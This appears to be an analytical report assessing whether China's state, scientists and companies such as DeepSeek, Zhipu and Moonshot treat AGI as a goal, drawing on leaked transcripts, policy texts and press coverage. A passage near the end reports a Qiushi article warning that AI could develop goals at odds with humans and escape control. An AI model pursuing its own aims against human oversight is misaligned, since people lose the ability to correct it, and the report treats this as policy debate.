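Many Chinese readers accepted the file because it sounded like Liang. 姚 points out that this is poor evidence that the file is genuine, because Liang's few interviews have made his way of talking so familiar that anyone could imitate it.

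Reports from before the leak are better evidence. 姚 notes that Bloomberg Law, citing anonymous sources, reported on 22 May that Liang had reaffirmed AGI as a goal in at least one investor meeting. In June, the South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* cited a source who said he had stressed AGI repeatedly at an online meeting the month before. Neither outlet could have taken this from the leaked file, which was compiled in July. Liang very probably did tell investors that AGI came first, although the exact figures are less certain.

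### Did he mean it?

Liang was asking investors for money and may soon ask for more. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) reports that DeepSeek started a second funding round in July at a valuation of about $71 billion and was preparing to list its shares in 2027. A promise of AGI probably supports that valuation better than a sales forecast. But Liang was already talking about AGI in a 2023 interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (暗涌Waves, 2023), when he had no outside investors to impress. *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (Geopolitechs, 2025) reports that a DeepSeek researcher described the company's purpose the same way at a conference in November 2025. Liang probably did not make up the goal for the fundraising.

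He also put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's first funding round, which raised more than 50 billion. The South China Morning Post reported that this would let him keep control of the company's direction. Investing that much seems to show commitment to the goal, but a founder who simply expected the shares to rise might have done the same, so it may not be strong evidence.

DeepSeek's prices raise the same problem. Liang says he could charge 50% more and lose few customers, but he sets prices so that new hardware pays for itself in ten months. He presents this as restraint that improves the odds of reaching AGI. He also says that other companies hosting DeepSeek's open models can't make a profit at that price, which gives DeepSeek a good commercial reason to keep it low.

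His refusal to make video generators is a little more convincing. He says video is a good business but has nothing to do with the upper limit of intelligence. A company mainly seeking revenue would be less likely to turn it down, although a small company short of chips might do so to stay focused.

The evidence that DeepSeek prioritises AGI is fairly strong, but it is much weaker evidence of the Chinese government's aims. The national AI fund invested in DeepSeek, but so did Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the founder of a bottled-water company, and these investors are very unlikely to have all had the same reason.

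### Ten reports of one speech

Dozens of articles followed the leak, and many relied on one another. The accounts here all go back to one meeting. 金融界's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reprinted a story by the technology site IT Home, which had relied on other sources. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) also relied on IT Home. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* repeated an account by Yicai, which had used the transcript. Two months later, Thompson cited the leak as a reason experts had become less certain that China wasn't pursuing AGI.

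In the example with made-up numbers, a reader who counted ten reports of one announcement as ten announcements would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and go from 30% to about 96%. The correct answer is still about 39%, because an insincere speech can produce ten articles as easily as a sincere one.

If Bloomberg and the South China Morning Post had different sources, their reports make it more likely that the transcript of Liang's remarks is accurate. The reports don't help show whether he was sincere, because everyone in the audience heard the same pitch.

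### The AGI Bar

Several foreign accounts of China's AI scene mention the AGI Bar. Qian's *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki* places it in Shanghai, but the first one is in Beijing. According to AsiaOne's *At Beijing AI-themed bar, DeepSeek tokens come with the pints* (2026), a developer named Song De opened it in 2025 in Zhongguancun, the city's technology district, and added a Shanghai branch only in June 2026.

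The house drink, also called AGI, is a glass of foam for 9.9 yuan. The Next Web's *A Beijing bar swapped free Wi-Fi for free DeepSeek tokens* explains it as a joke about the hype around the industry. Customers get free use of a DeepSeek model running on two Nvidia machines, and a screen shows job openings at AI companies. Song says the bar is losing money and gives away at least ten times as many drinks as it sells.

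This bar doesn't show that China is racing to AGI, because one like it could open wherever many AI engineers live, whether their employers were building AGI or selling customer-service software. Qian treats "AGI" here as a business buzzword and finds the term used the same way on a much larger scale in "Way to AGI", an online guide that has drawn more than two million visitors. Only three of the 129 foreign information sources it recommends focus explicitly on AGI. Among hundreds of documents, Qian found two articles that discuss AGI as a concept, both by the same author. Much of the rest teaches people to build simple chatbots and make money from them.

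Conversations in the bar might be better evidence of China's aims than the bar's name. Song says that people from competing laboratories sit at the same tables, and Z.ai has held parties there. A visitor would learn something by asking twenty engineers what their teams were working on, but the answers would mainly reflect the kind of engineer who likes going to an AI-themed bar.

### Can research papers show what a state wants?

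CSET tried a more systematic method in a 2023 study of Chinese scientific papers, most of them from 2018 to 2022. The researchers listed twelve areas they considered precursors to AGI, including memory, common-sense reasoning, awareness, and learning through a physical body. They then searched Chinese and English sources for papers in these areas by scientists working in China.

The researchers then scored the papers and looked for further work by anyone whose paper scored at least three points. A paper got two points if their expert thought it significant, and one point each for a well-ranked journal, a major state funder, many citations and many downloads. After more searching and several rounds of pruning, they had 850 papers.

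These papers covered all twelve areas, and another category of 61 papers discussed AGI itself without tackling a particular problem. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine. It also found that the work was concentrated in Beijing, where five institutions accounted for 70% of the papers. That figure is probably too high, because it adds the institutions' separate totals and so counts a paper twice if it has authors at two of them.

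The method is good at finding AGI-related research if it exists, but it can't show how important that research is. The researchers deliberately left out thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, surveillance and other routine applications, so the 850 papers don't show what share of Chinese AI research concerns AGI. CSET acknowledges that the choice of papers depended on expert opinion that outsiders can't reproduce. CSET also didn't run the same search on another country. Scientists in Britain and Canada also write about memory, perception and robot navigation, so without a comparison it is hard to know whether China's output is unusual.

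One result partly addresses this objection. In earlier work, CSET had named 20 Chinese organisations that seemed from their public statements to be pursuing AGI. Seventeen of them appeared in the new collection, averaging 25 papers each, compared with about four for all the Chinese institutions. So organisations that talked about AGI published more of the relevant research. But several of them, such as Peking University and Tsinghua, are among the country's biggest research universities and publish more in almost every field.

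The papers are much better evidence of what Chinese scientists were aiming for than of what the state was aiming for. Many researchers were working on problems that matter for AGI, and some of them wanted to build it, but a government that only wanted better robots or medical devices would have funded much of the same work. CSET briefly mentions stronger evidence of state intent. In October 2022, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence gained national status as host of China's only national key laboratory for the subject. That was an official decision with AGI in its name, at least on one translation of the Chinese phrase.

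The study is also dated. It covers the years before DeepSeek existed and did not focus specifically on large language models, which most of the leading companies now use. CSET warns that modelling human cognition may not be the quickest way to AGI, so the papers could reflect China's interest in AGI fairly well and still be a poor measure of its progress.

### Errors of inference

The most common mistake is to treat China as one actor. In *Topology of "China AI"*, afraw interviewed an engineer at a large Chinese technology company who called "Chinese AI" merely "a geopolitical label". He divided the field into seven overlapping circles that work differently, including universities, the big technology companies, state-led industry bodies, and start-ups with their investors. He put DeepSeek in a circle of its own. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also describes the outlook of Liang Wenfeng,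 DeepSeek's founder, as "confidently singular". If they are right, DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI is one of the least typical in China, even though it is the best documented.

Outsiders can also get conflicting accounts of China's plans without anyone lying. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a visit to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their models. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced models. Graylin suggested that the laboratories might not know what officials were planning, that officials might disagree among themselves, or that the restrictions might be narrower than they sounded. The draft rules of October, which exempted models already open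 to the public, fit the last explanation best.

Outsiders can also misread China by assuming that its leaders and engineers think as people in Silicon Valley do. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans fit every new development into a story about approaching AGI, whereas China's political leaders look at new evidence without assuming that conclusion. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories use "AGI" to mean a system smart enough to do human work, and regard it as one long-term goal among several. An American who hears a Chinese executive say "AGI" might therefore imagine a much more dramatic plan than the executive intends.

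The opposite assumption, that Chinese thinking must be different, can also mislead. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Qian writes that Chinese scientists expect AGI to develop through contact with the physical world rather than through software rapidly improving itself. That may be true of many of them, but Liang puts self-improving software before robots, which is close to the American view.

Liang's transcript is long, which makes it especially easy to quote selectively. A writer could quote him on the "main line" to show that DeepSeek cares only about AGI, or present it as an ordinary business by quoting his remark that the company has to survive or his hope of earning several hundred million dollars from business customers this year. A writer can also choose any figure from six months to two years for the gap with America. 林's article gives only Liang's ambition to cut the gap to six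 or three months, so its readers don't learn how far behind he thinks China is now. A fair summary would give the whole range and point out that he contradicts himself.

People also treat an organisation's silence about AGI as evidence that it isn't pursuing it, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the organisation would normally announce such work. In the made-up example, 90% of firms that prioritise AGI announce it, so hearing nothing from a firm should lower the chance that it prioritises AGI from 30% to about 10%. If half of the military laboratories pursuing AGI would keep quiet about it, and 60% of the others would also have nothing to announce, a laboratory's silence lowers the chance only to about 26%. CSET cautions that countries do not usually share strategic research, so published papers may not give the full picture.

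Secrecy isn't evidence of a hidden programme either. CSET warns that hiding research can lead rivals into errors like the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief during the Cold War that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles. DeepSeek's refusal to comment on the transcript should count for very little, because the company rarely talks to reporters and would probably have said nothing whether the transcript was real or fake.

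### What anecdotes are good for

One can reasonably object to ranking anecdotes so low. Official documents leave out whatever their writers find embarrassing, and budgets may use misleading labels, so a private conversation can be the only way to learn some things. People at the Shanghai conference told Graylin several things that an official plan would probably not include. They said that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that Chinese laboratories still trained their best models largely on Nvidia hardware through partners abroad. They also said that central and local governments both wanted shares in start-ups, and that companies hoping to expand overseas often resisted.

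One well-supported account of Liang's meeting would be enough to refute the claim that nobody important in Chinese AI takes AGI seriously. Showing that AGI is a national priority requires much more evidence, because that is a claim about many people and institutions.

Remarks that go against the speaker's own interests deserve extra weight, but whether a remark does so can depend on who is listening. Liang told investors that DeepSeek can't afford to train the largest models. That admission may have served his interests, because a shortage of chips is a good reason to ask investors for money.

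Anecdotes are most useful when they lead to something outsiders can check. Graylin left Shanghai believing that DeepSeek was moving into multimodal AI, which handles images and sound as well as text, because the company considered it necessary for AGI. Liang had told investors in May that multimodal AI was only a component, not part of the main line. DeepSeek may have changed its mind in those two months, or one of the accounts may be wrong, and its next models should help show which. Liang also said that ideally he would spend the money from the fundraising within six months, because it was better to have Nvidia chips than cash in the bank. If DeepSeek lists its shares in 2027 as planned, its financial statements should show whether he did.

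## Do China's official plans make AGI a goal?

Chinese policy documents have contained the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* since 2017, usually in one line of a document on a broader subject. In March 2026 it appeared in the Five-Year Plan, which calls for the country to "explore" paths towards the technology. Some analysts take this as confirmation that Beijing wants AGI. Others think the planners were only noting a research topic, and a few doubt that the phrase means AGI at all.

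### How much weight a text carries

A Politburo readout is the short summary that state media publish after the Party's top leaders meet in private. One sentence in it can set the direction of policy for the whole country, but it rarely comes with a number or a budget. The Five-Year Plan is much broader. A reader commenting on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online post about the 2026 plan, points out that the plan's priorities usually affect which provincial leaders are promoted. The 2017 AI plan did not have that influence on promotions.

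| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | What officials have to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo readout | The Party's top leaders | Follow the line, usually without numbers or money |
| Five-Year Plan | The Party leadership and the national legislature | Write programmes of their own for the next five years |
| Government work report | The premier | Deliver the coming year's tasks |
| State Council plan or opinions | The cabinet | Carry out assigned tasks, often by a set date |
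| Ministry call for projects | One ministry | Choose and fund particular teams |
| Municipal measures | One city | Use the city's own money and data |
| Signed article in an official outlet | The author, and the editors who printed it | Nothing |

The higher-level documents tend to be vague. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the new plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes five-year plans as high-level guidance that leaves Beijing flexible about how to reach its aims. When the leadership uses a new phrase without defining it, Party newspapers often explain it afterwards. These explanations are useful because the editors have a good idea of what their superiors meant, but they can't change a Politburo decision.

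### A phrase in the 2017 plan

The State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Its numerical targets were all for the size of the industry, with the core AI business to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

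The disputed phrase, 通用人工智能数学模型, appears in a technical box listing eight areas of basic theory. It is ambiguous because *tongyong* ("general" or "common") can describe either the intelligence or the models. The Jamestown Foundation translates the phrase as "general artificial intelligence mathematical models" and concludes that generalizable intelligence was already a core research target. DigiChina translates it as "common AI data models", which would mean the State Council was asking for mathematical tools that many AI systems could share.

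Jamestown also cites the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on examples not in the training data. A program that only finds tumours in scans can generalise well, so the phrase is poor evidence of an interest in AGI.

In a more ambitious line, which Jamestown does not quote, the drafters call for systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". But the line comes from a passage about hybrid intelligence, in which people and machines work together, so they may not have meant that machines alone would exceed human intelligence.

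The 2017 plan therefore shows that China wanted to lead the world in AI, but not that it wanted AGI. Qian thinks Beijing has since become interested in AGI, but accepts in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that "general-purpose AI" was a safe translation at the time. In 2018, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that scientists should "bravely venture" into uncharted areas of AI. Jamestown acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI, but argues that his programme presupposed the ambition to build it. But Xi could have said much the same about any science in which China was behind.

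### The Politburo and the ministries in 2023

In late April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo used the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("general artificial intelligence") in a readout for the first time. In the Chinese text, quoted in Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing the technology, create an environment for innovation and attach importance to preventing risks. The same verb, *zhongshi* ("attach importance to"), applies to both the technology and the risks. It means to take something seriously, which is much weaker than an order to build it.

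State newspapers then explained the phrase in different ways. A couple of months later, a People's Daily article contrasted it with specialised AI, which suggests it meant systems that can do many kinds of task, and said such systems were still at an early stage. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate about China's intentions treats this as the authoritative clarification. But Heide found that Economic Daily, the state newspaper for economic policy, also quoted the Politburo and defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Economic Daily did not compare the system with a human, so its definition is not quite AGI, but it is closer to AGI than the sceptic's version because it includes autonomy and creativity as well as versatility.

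The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology used the phrase for one focus of a funding round in 2023, listing the technology beside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. According to ChinaTalk, projects were supposed to set up data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the processors used to train AI models, by 2025. American companies were by then building clusters of 100,000, roughly a hundred times as many. The ministry's figure may have been only a minimum for each project, but a ministry that expected AGI soon, and expected it to matter more than anything else on the list, would probably have asked for more.

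### What Beijing's city government wanted

The city of Beijing was much more specific. In May 2023 it published measures to promote "general artificial intelligence innovation and development", along with a plan for partnerships with industry. Heide reports that the city called the need for computing power "urgent". It wanted Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre to pool their processors and subsidise developers, and it planned to add capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. A second partnership, with nine initial members, would supply training data, and the city was considering opening some of its own records.

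These measures are meant to help companies train large language models, and on their own they would fit either translation. The research section is more revealing. The city wanted to fund work on reasoning and agents, and to "explore new paths" to *tongyong rengong zhineng* through embodied and brain-inspired systems. Making a better office chatbot doesn't require a brain-inspired system. The city also wanted research on aligning AI with human intentions, which becomes more important as systems act more independently.

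But the applications the city listed were medicine, finance, driverless cars and government services. ChinaTalk's sceptic finds the same emphasis in the plans of Anhui and Guangdong provinces. More than 300 teams entered a national competition that Anhui held in December 2023 for innovative applications of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and Inner Mongolia held one for more than 120 companies. Because AGI does not exist yet, officials must have been using the phrase, at least in these competitions, for the large models that companies already had.

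Local officials therefore used the phrase in both senses within the same year. The number of Chinese AGI programmes a reader finds can range from none, if the phrase is always translated as "general-purpose AI", to a great many, if it is always translated as "AGI".

### Xi's study session and the AI+ opinions

Xi returned to AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. He told the leadership to seize the opportunity and gain the advantage in AI, and called for progress in basic theory as well as hardware and software that China controls. Jamestown describes this as "a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon". That reading relies heavily on inference, because none of the lines Jamestown quotes from Xi mentions AGI. Jamestown notes in a footnote that participants were told that enterprises should lead innovation and that AI should help upgrade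 traditional industries.

The choice of speaker is slightly better evidence. Qian reports that Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo that day. Zheng thinks of AGI as a machine that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world, so Politburo members may have heard a serious account of AGI from someone who believes in it. But the leadership regularly invites academics to explain new technologies, and hearing about AGI doesn't mean adopting it as policy.

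DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang, reportedly to discuss the draft of the 2025 government work report. The final report promoted the AI+ initiative, the wide application of large models, and phones and computers with built-in AI. ChinaTalk's sceptic remarks that if Liang hoped to interest the premier in AGI, he seems to have failed.

In June the industry ministry held a meeting on how to follow Xi's instructions. Officials were to coordinate "general large models" with models for particular industries, and use both in manufacturing. The ministry's phrase, 通用大模型, means general-purpose large models, which companies had been selling for two years. Jamestown nevertheless sees this as the moment when AGI entered national industrial strategy.

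The State Council issued its AI+ opinions in August 2025. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, an introduction to a translated Chinese essay, lists the six areas in which officials were to spread AI:

- science and technology
- industry
- consumer goods
- public welfare
- government
- international cooperation

The State Council expected AI to bring a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces and set milestones running to 2035. It called for AI models for science, companies built around AI from the start, and agents sold as a service. Cowhig's summary of the science programme includes automated research and engineering, which would be useful to a laboratory trying to build AGI. Qian reports that state-backed laboratories have used AI+ to justify research on agents and on AI for science that they regard as work towards AGI.

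Jamestown concludes that the State Council made "applied AGI" a benchmark for national modernisation, but none of the passages it quotes contains *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI. The opinions are good evidence that China's leaders expect AI to change the whole economy, though a government could expect that of human-supervised AI, as earlier governments did of electricity, without planning to build a machine that matches a person.

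### The sentence in the 2026 plan

The Five-Year Plan has the clearest wording so far. It encourages innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence (many simple agents working together), and then includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which Qian translates as "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence promotes the parallel development of general-purpose and industry-specific large models, and directs companies to use valuable applications to improve them.

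Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, argues in DigiChina's forum that *tongyong* refers to how many uses a tool has, so the phrase means "general-purpose AI". American definitions, by contrast, usually depend on human-like intelligence. In the same forum, Triolo reads the phrase as AGI, though he was one of the four translators who wrote "common AI" in 2017. He need not have changed his mind about the language, because the two phrases come from very different sentences and the translation depends heavily on context.

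In 2026 the context favours reading the term as "AGI". The drafters told the country to explore paths to it, which would be odd if they meant AI with many uses, because the country already had that and they promoted it in the next sentence. The four technologies named just beforehand also make more sense as possible routes to a new kind of system than as features of existing chatbots.

In 2023 the city of Beijing wrote 探索通用人工智能新路径, "explore new paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*", and the national planners used almost the same words three years later. In the city's measures, the new paths were embodied and brain-inspired systems, so the phrase clearly meant something beyond the large models of the day. The national drafters may have borrowed the words without that meaning, but the simplest explanation is that they adopted the meaning too.

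Other official outlets now use the phrase in a similar way. In January 2026, People's Daily published a discussion between Peng Fei, one of its commentators, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Peng began by noting people's enthusiasm for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, then turned to superintelligence as a separate subject. English speakers also usually treat AGI as a stage below superintelligence. In August, Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who co-founded Zhipu, called the technology the "commanding height" of future industries in Guangming Daily, another state newspaper. He also wrote that China was still behind the leading international level. He could have meant that China was behind in working toward AGI, which nobody has built, but the remark also fits a looser meaning of the phrase.

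There are still two reasons for caution about the 2026 sentence. First, plans contain repetition, and a committee may list a broad category and then an example of it without intending a distinction. Second, even if "AGI" is the right translation, the drafters did not define it. They could have meant a system with the autonomy and creativity that Economic Daily described, or one that does most human work. Nothing in the sentence suggests the sudden transformation that many people in Silicon Valley expect.

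The distinction between general-purpose large models and AGI in the 2026 sentence also creates a difficulty for Jamestown. If general-purpose large models are not AGI in the Five-Year Plan, they were presumably not AGI when the industry ministry discussed them in June 2025. An analyst cannot consistently use the distinction to show that the 2026 planners meant AGI and also count every official mention of general-purpose models as support for AGI.

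### Was AGI a priority?

A correct translation shows only that the plan includes AGI, along with many other things. The plan mentions AI more than fifty times but AGI only in that one sentence. Costigan notes that the government work report, the one-year plan released at the same time, does not mention AGI, which she says was not pressing enough to include there. Qian adds that the Five-Year Plan's executive summary also leaves it out.

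The plans also differ in their verbs. Planners want to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in core technologies such as advanced chips and to promote general-purpose models, but only to explore AGI. Chinese officials choose such words carefully, because their subordinates use the wording to decide how much money and attention something needs. A provincial official who has to show results on AI adoption by 2027 can safely leave AGI exploration to others.

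Every target in China's official plans that has a number and a date concerns adoption or the size of the industry, which is the main evidence that Beijing values AI chiefly as an economic tool. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, has said that China will not "blindly follow trends" or join unrestrained international competition. Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI strategy, thinks that getting AI to everyone matters more for China than the grand narrative of AGI. Kyle Chan and Matt Sheehan understand the leadership's aims in much the same way. The Wire China contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

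The lack of an AGI target is weaker evidence than it looks. A government that badly wanted AGI might still set its numerical targets for factories using AI, because officials can count those and nobody knows how to measure progress toward AGI. But it could set targets for the resources AGI research uses, such as the number of processors in a single cluster. Triolo notes that the new plan does propose to "explore" very large computing clusters, though "explore" is the same cautious verb as before.

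The term "economic tool" is also a little too narrow for AI. Xi described AI in 2018 as a way to gain the initiative in global technological competition, and officials have repeated the idea since. The leadership plainly wants AI for national power as well as growth. But this doesn't show whether it thinks the decisive form of AI will be AGI or many ordinary systems in factories, hospitals and armies.

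Jamestown describes frontier research and adoption as two parts of one strategy, and CSET's researchers also hold that the two go together. In Jamestown's account, adoption brings growth and political legitimacy now, while frontier research gives China advanced technology that no foreign government can cut off. On this view, a document's many references to hospitals and factories aren't evidence against an AGI goal. China's 2026 plan fits this account well, since it discusses AGI and industry-specific models in neighbouring sentences.

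If texts about AGI and texts about factory software both support this account, no policy document could count against it. Better evidence that AGI is a priority would be a decision to give up something else for it, such as putting AGI ahead of adoption when the two conflicted. None of these policy texts records such a decision.

Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She thinks the idea has been moving up from scientists to officials. The technologies named in the Five-Year Plan closely match the routes to AGI that prominent researchers had already proposed, and Zheng's briefing shows one way such ideas reach top leaders. Her account explains better than either of the stronger views why the wording grew more definite between 2017 and 2026 while the commitment attached to it stayed so small.

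Qian also warns against relying on official vocabulary at all. Some Chinese laboratories already use AI to improve AI without calling it a path to AGI, so American analysts who search for the term will miss them. The reverse also happens, as when a city labels a hospital software programme AGI. Policy texts are good evidence of what officials will reward, but not of what engineers are doing.

### Chen Yixin and the Party's fears

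Officials' fears about AI can hint at what they expect it to become. On 13 September 2026, the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published a long essay on AI risk in a magazine run by the internet regulator. A few days earlier, leading American AI executives had called for slower development.

Chen began with Xi's instructions. In Cowhig's translation, China must treat AI as a strategic industry, mobilise resources nationwide and take "an application-oriented approach", with security as the baseline. Nationwide mobilisation is a phrase associated with the whole-nation system, the Chinese term for concentrating resources on one strategic project, as China did to build nuclear weapons. Here the minister used the phrase about applications. His speech therefore supports both Jamestown's view that the effort is national and Chan's view that its aim is practical.

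Chen's main worry was what hostile people could do with AI. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported his warning of threats to "political security, institutional security and ideological security". He said enemies could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and turn people against one another. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that he put social stability first and cyberthreats second, and never mentioned human extinction. Chen also discussed AI that finds flaws in computer systems and writes malware to exploit them. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) likewise highlights this danger to critical infrastructure. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presents the essay mainly as a call for better regulation, because the technology was advancing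 faster than the law.

In all of these dangers, people use AI as a tool, which fits the view that the leadership doesn't think much about AGI. But Chen, as state security minister, is responsible for protecting the Party from its enemies, and he would probably have put hostile propaganda at the top of his list even if he expected AGI next year. His essay is therefore better evidence of his ministry's priorities than of the leadership's expectations about AGI.

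### An "intelligence explosion" in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published an article warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and could threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). An intelligence explosion usually means a rapid increase in capability through recursive self-improvement. Sheehan considers the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

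The translation is also uncertain. Some Chinese readers take the journal's phrase, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which might be no more than a period of fast progress. The warning about survival is much less ambiguous. Whoever wrote it was thinking about AI that pursues its own aims, not about a better tool for spreading rumours.

ChinaTalk's believer argues that anyone who worries about extinction from AI must also believe that extremely powerful AI is possible. That seems right, and the *Qiushi* article is good evidence that people close to the Party's centre take the possibility seriously. It doesn't show that they want to build such a system. Fear of an intelligence explosion could lead a government to race for control of it, to hold back, or to seek an agreement with its rivals. Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen three days after the article appeared, and Trump said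 afterwards that they had agreed to work on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Qiushi*'s editors may have had that meeting in mind.

The article did not call for slower development, and it may express only the journal's own view. The People's Daily discussion in January had gone further. 彭 and 曾 (2026) considered how to prevent a race to superintelligence, and Zeng said that today's methods of training AI on human feedback would probably fail to control a superintelligent system. He thought it better to slow down a little than to rush humanity into disaster. But he was speaking as a scientist who specialises in AI safety, and his remarks were not binding on officials.

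Xi has raised the subject himself, though only as a question. In a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, which Guangming Daily quoted in November, he asked how people should live with machines once machines begin to think. He then asked about algorithms in decision-making, ethics, and the gap between rich and poor countries. He also promoted AI+.

A week after the *Qiushi* article, the Central Party School's newspaper, Study Times, printed a much calmer view. Liu Wenqiang, the Party secretary of a state research institute for the electronics industry, wrote that AI had never stopped being a tool. He wanted people to keep the final say over decisions that affect safety or the public interest, but he warned against restricting the use of intelligent machines because of "subjective conjecture" about losing control of them. Liu's optimism is unsurprising, since his institute exists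 to promote industry. But it is surprising that two Party publications disagreed so openly about whether AI might escape human control. Their editors would probably not have allowed this if the leadership had already settled the question.

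## Are Chinese companies and scientists trying to build AGI?

Several Chinese companies have named AGI as their goal much more plainly than their government has. DeepSeek gets most of the attention because of its founder's leaked remarks to investors, but Qian finds the same goal at other start-ups and among members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A company can say it is pursuing AGI without doing so, so it helps to compare each company's statements with what it builds and who pays for it.

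### What the companies say and what they sell

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, argues that a model can't get beyond what people have already expressed if it learns only from existing data. He thinks that once AI works in more of the physical world, it can improve itself by building its own training infrastructure, getting better data and upgrading its own design. After enough rounds of this, he expects its intelligence to surpass its training. Wu has a commercial interest in this prediction, because he also runs a cloud computing business and customers who believe him will want to rent more computers.

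Much of the work on Alibaba's Qwen models serves those customers. Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, said at a Beijing summit in January 2026 that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of computing power into next-generation research. His own side, he said, used the vast majority of its computing power just to meet delivery requirements, according to ChinaTalk's translated transcript, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Alibaba may really want to build AGI, but serving paying customers seems to come first.

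Zhipu gave up more to pursue its ambition. In 2019 Tang Jie's laboratory at Tsinghua University was doing well internationally in knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, and in a related kind of neural network. The laboratory paused both lines of research to work on large models, and Zhipu grew out of it the same year. Because this was three years before ChatGPT, it is fairly strong evidence that the laboratory believed in large models, but less clear evidence that it believed in AGI. In July 2026 Tang told employees in an internal letter that the company would launch an AGI research programme, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026).

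Zhipu sells access to its GLM models, which are strongest in coding and agents, and ChinaTalk describes the company as focused on state customers. Those customers probably care more about working software than about AGI, but Zhipu's investors may not. Yicai Global's *Z.AI's Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion* reports that the shares rose from HK$116 in January to almost HK$3,000 in June, then lost three-quarters of their value by mid-September. By then Zhipu had spent everything it raised when it listed and was trying to raise about $5 billion more. Tang therefore has at least as much reason as DeepSeek's founder to promise investors something extraordinary.

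Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, has said that his mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models, according to American Affairs. At the January summit he said that abandoning AGI would mean abandoning the upper limit of human civilisation, an argument he took from a conversation with Kimi, his company's own model. His technical talk was about getting more learning out of each piece of text and handling longer documents. Moonshot sells access to Kimi, and the K2 version can make two or three hundred calls to outside tools during a task. Both the research and the product fit his theory of AGI, but they would also suit a company that only wanted to sell a good coding agent.

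MiniMax's aims are harder to judge. Its chief executive, Yan Junjie, says that AGI is inherently multimodal, but Qian reports that many Chinese competitors see the company as purely commercial. Unlike DeepSeek's founder, Yan considers video part of the work on AGI. That view also suits MiniMax's business, which is making consumer apps, including a video generator.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who came from OpenAI, said in June 2026 that his personal goal was to build a long-term AGI organisation in China, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He wants the organisation to combine basic model training, products and exploratory research. Tencent owns WeChat and a large games business, and Yao said he joined partly because the company's many products give him good problems to solve. Tencent's leaders may share his goal, or they may have hired him simply to make better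 models for WeChat.

Chan thinks the industry as a whole cares more about efficient models, adoption and putting AI into physical machines than about AGI. The companies' own accounts of their customers and computing power mostly support him. They also show that a company can want AGI and still spend most of its time on other work.

### Those who put deployment first

Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the telecoms and chip company Huawei, says China uses AI to solve practical problems of development, whereas Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. He caricatures the American companies, which also sell software to businesses. The contrast suits Huawei's interests, because it sells equipment to the mines, ports and factories that Ren wants AI to help. Huawei also makes chips for training and running large models, so it can supply companies that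 want AGI without sharing their belief in it.

Gong Ke similarly thinks that getting AI to everyone matters more than AGI, but his view is harder to explain by commercial interest because he runs a research institute. Many AI governance researchers in China go further and tell Qian's side of the field that DeepSeek, and perhaps now Zhipu, are the only laboratories pursuing AGI.

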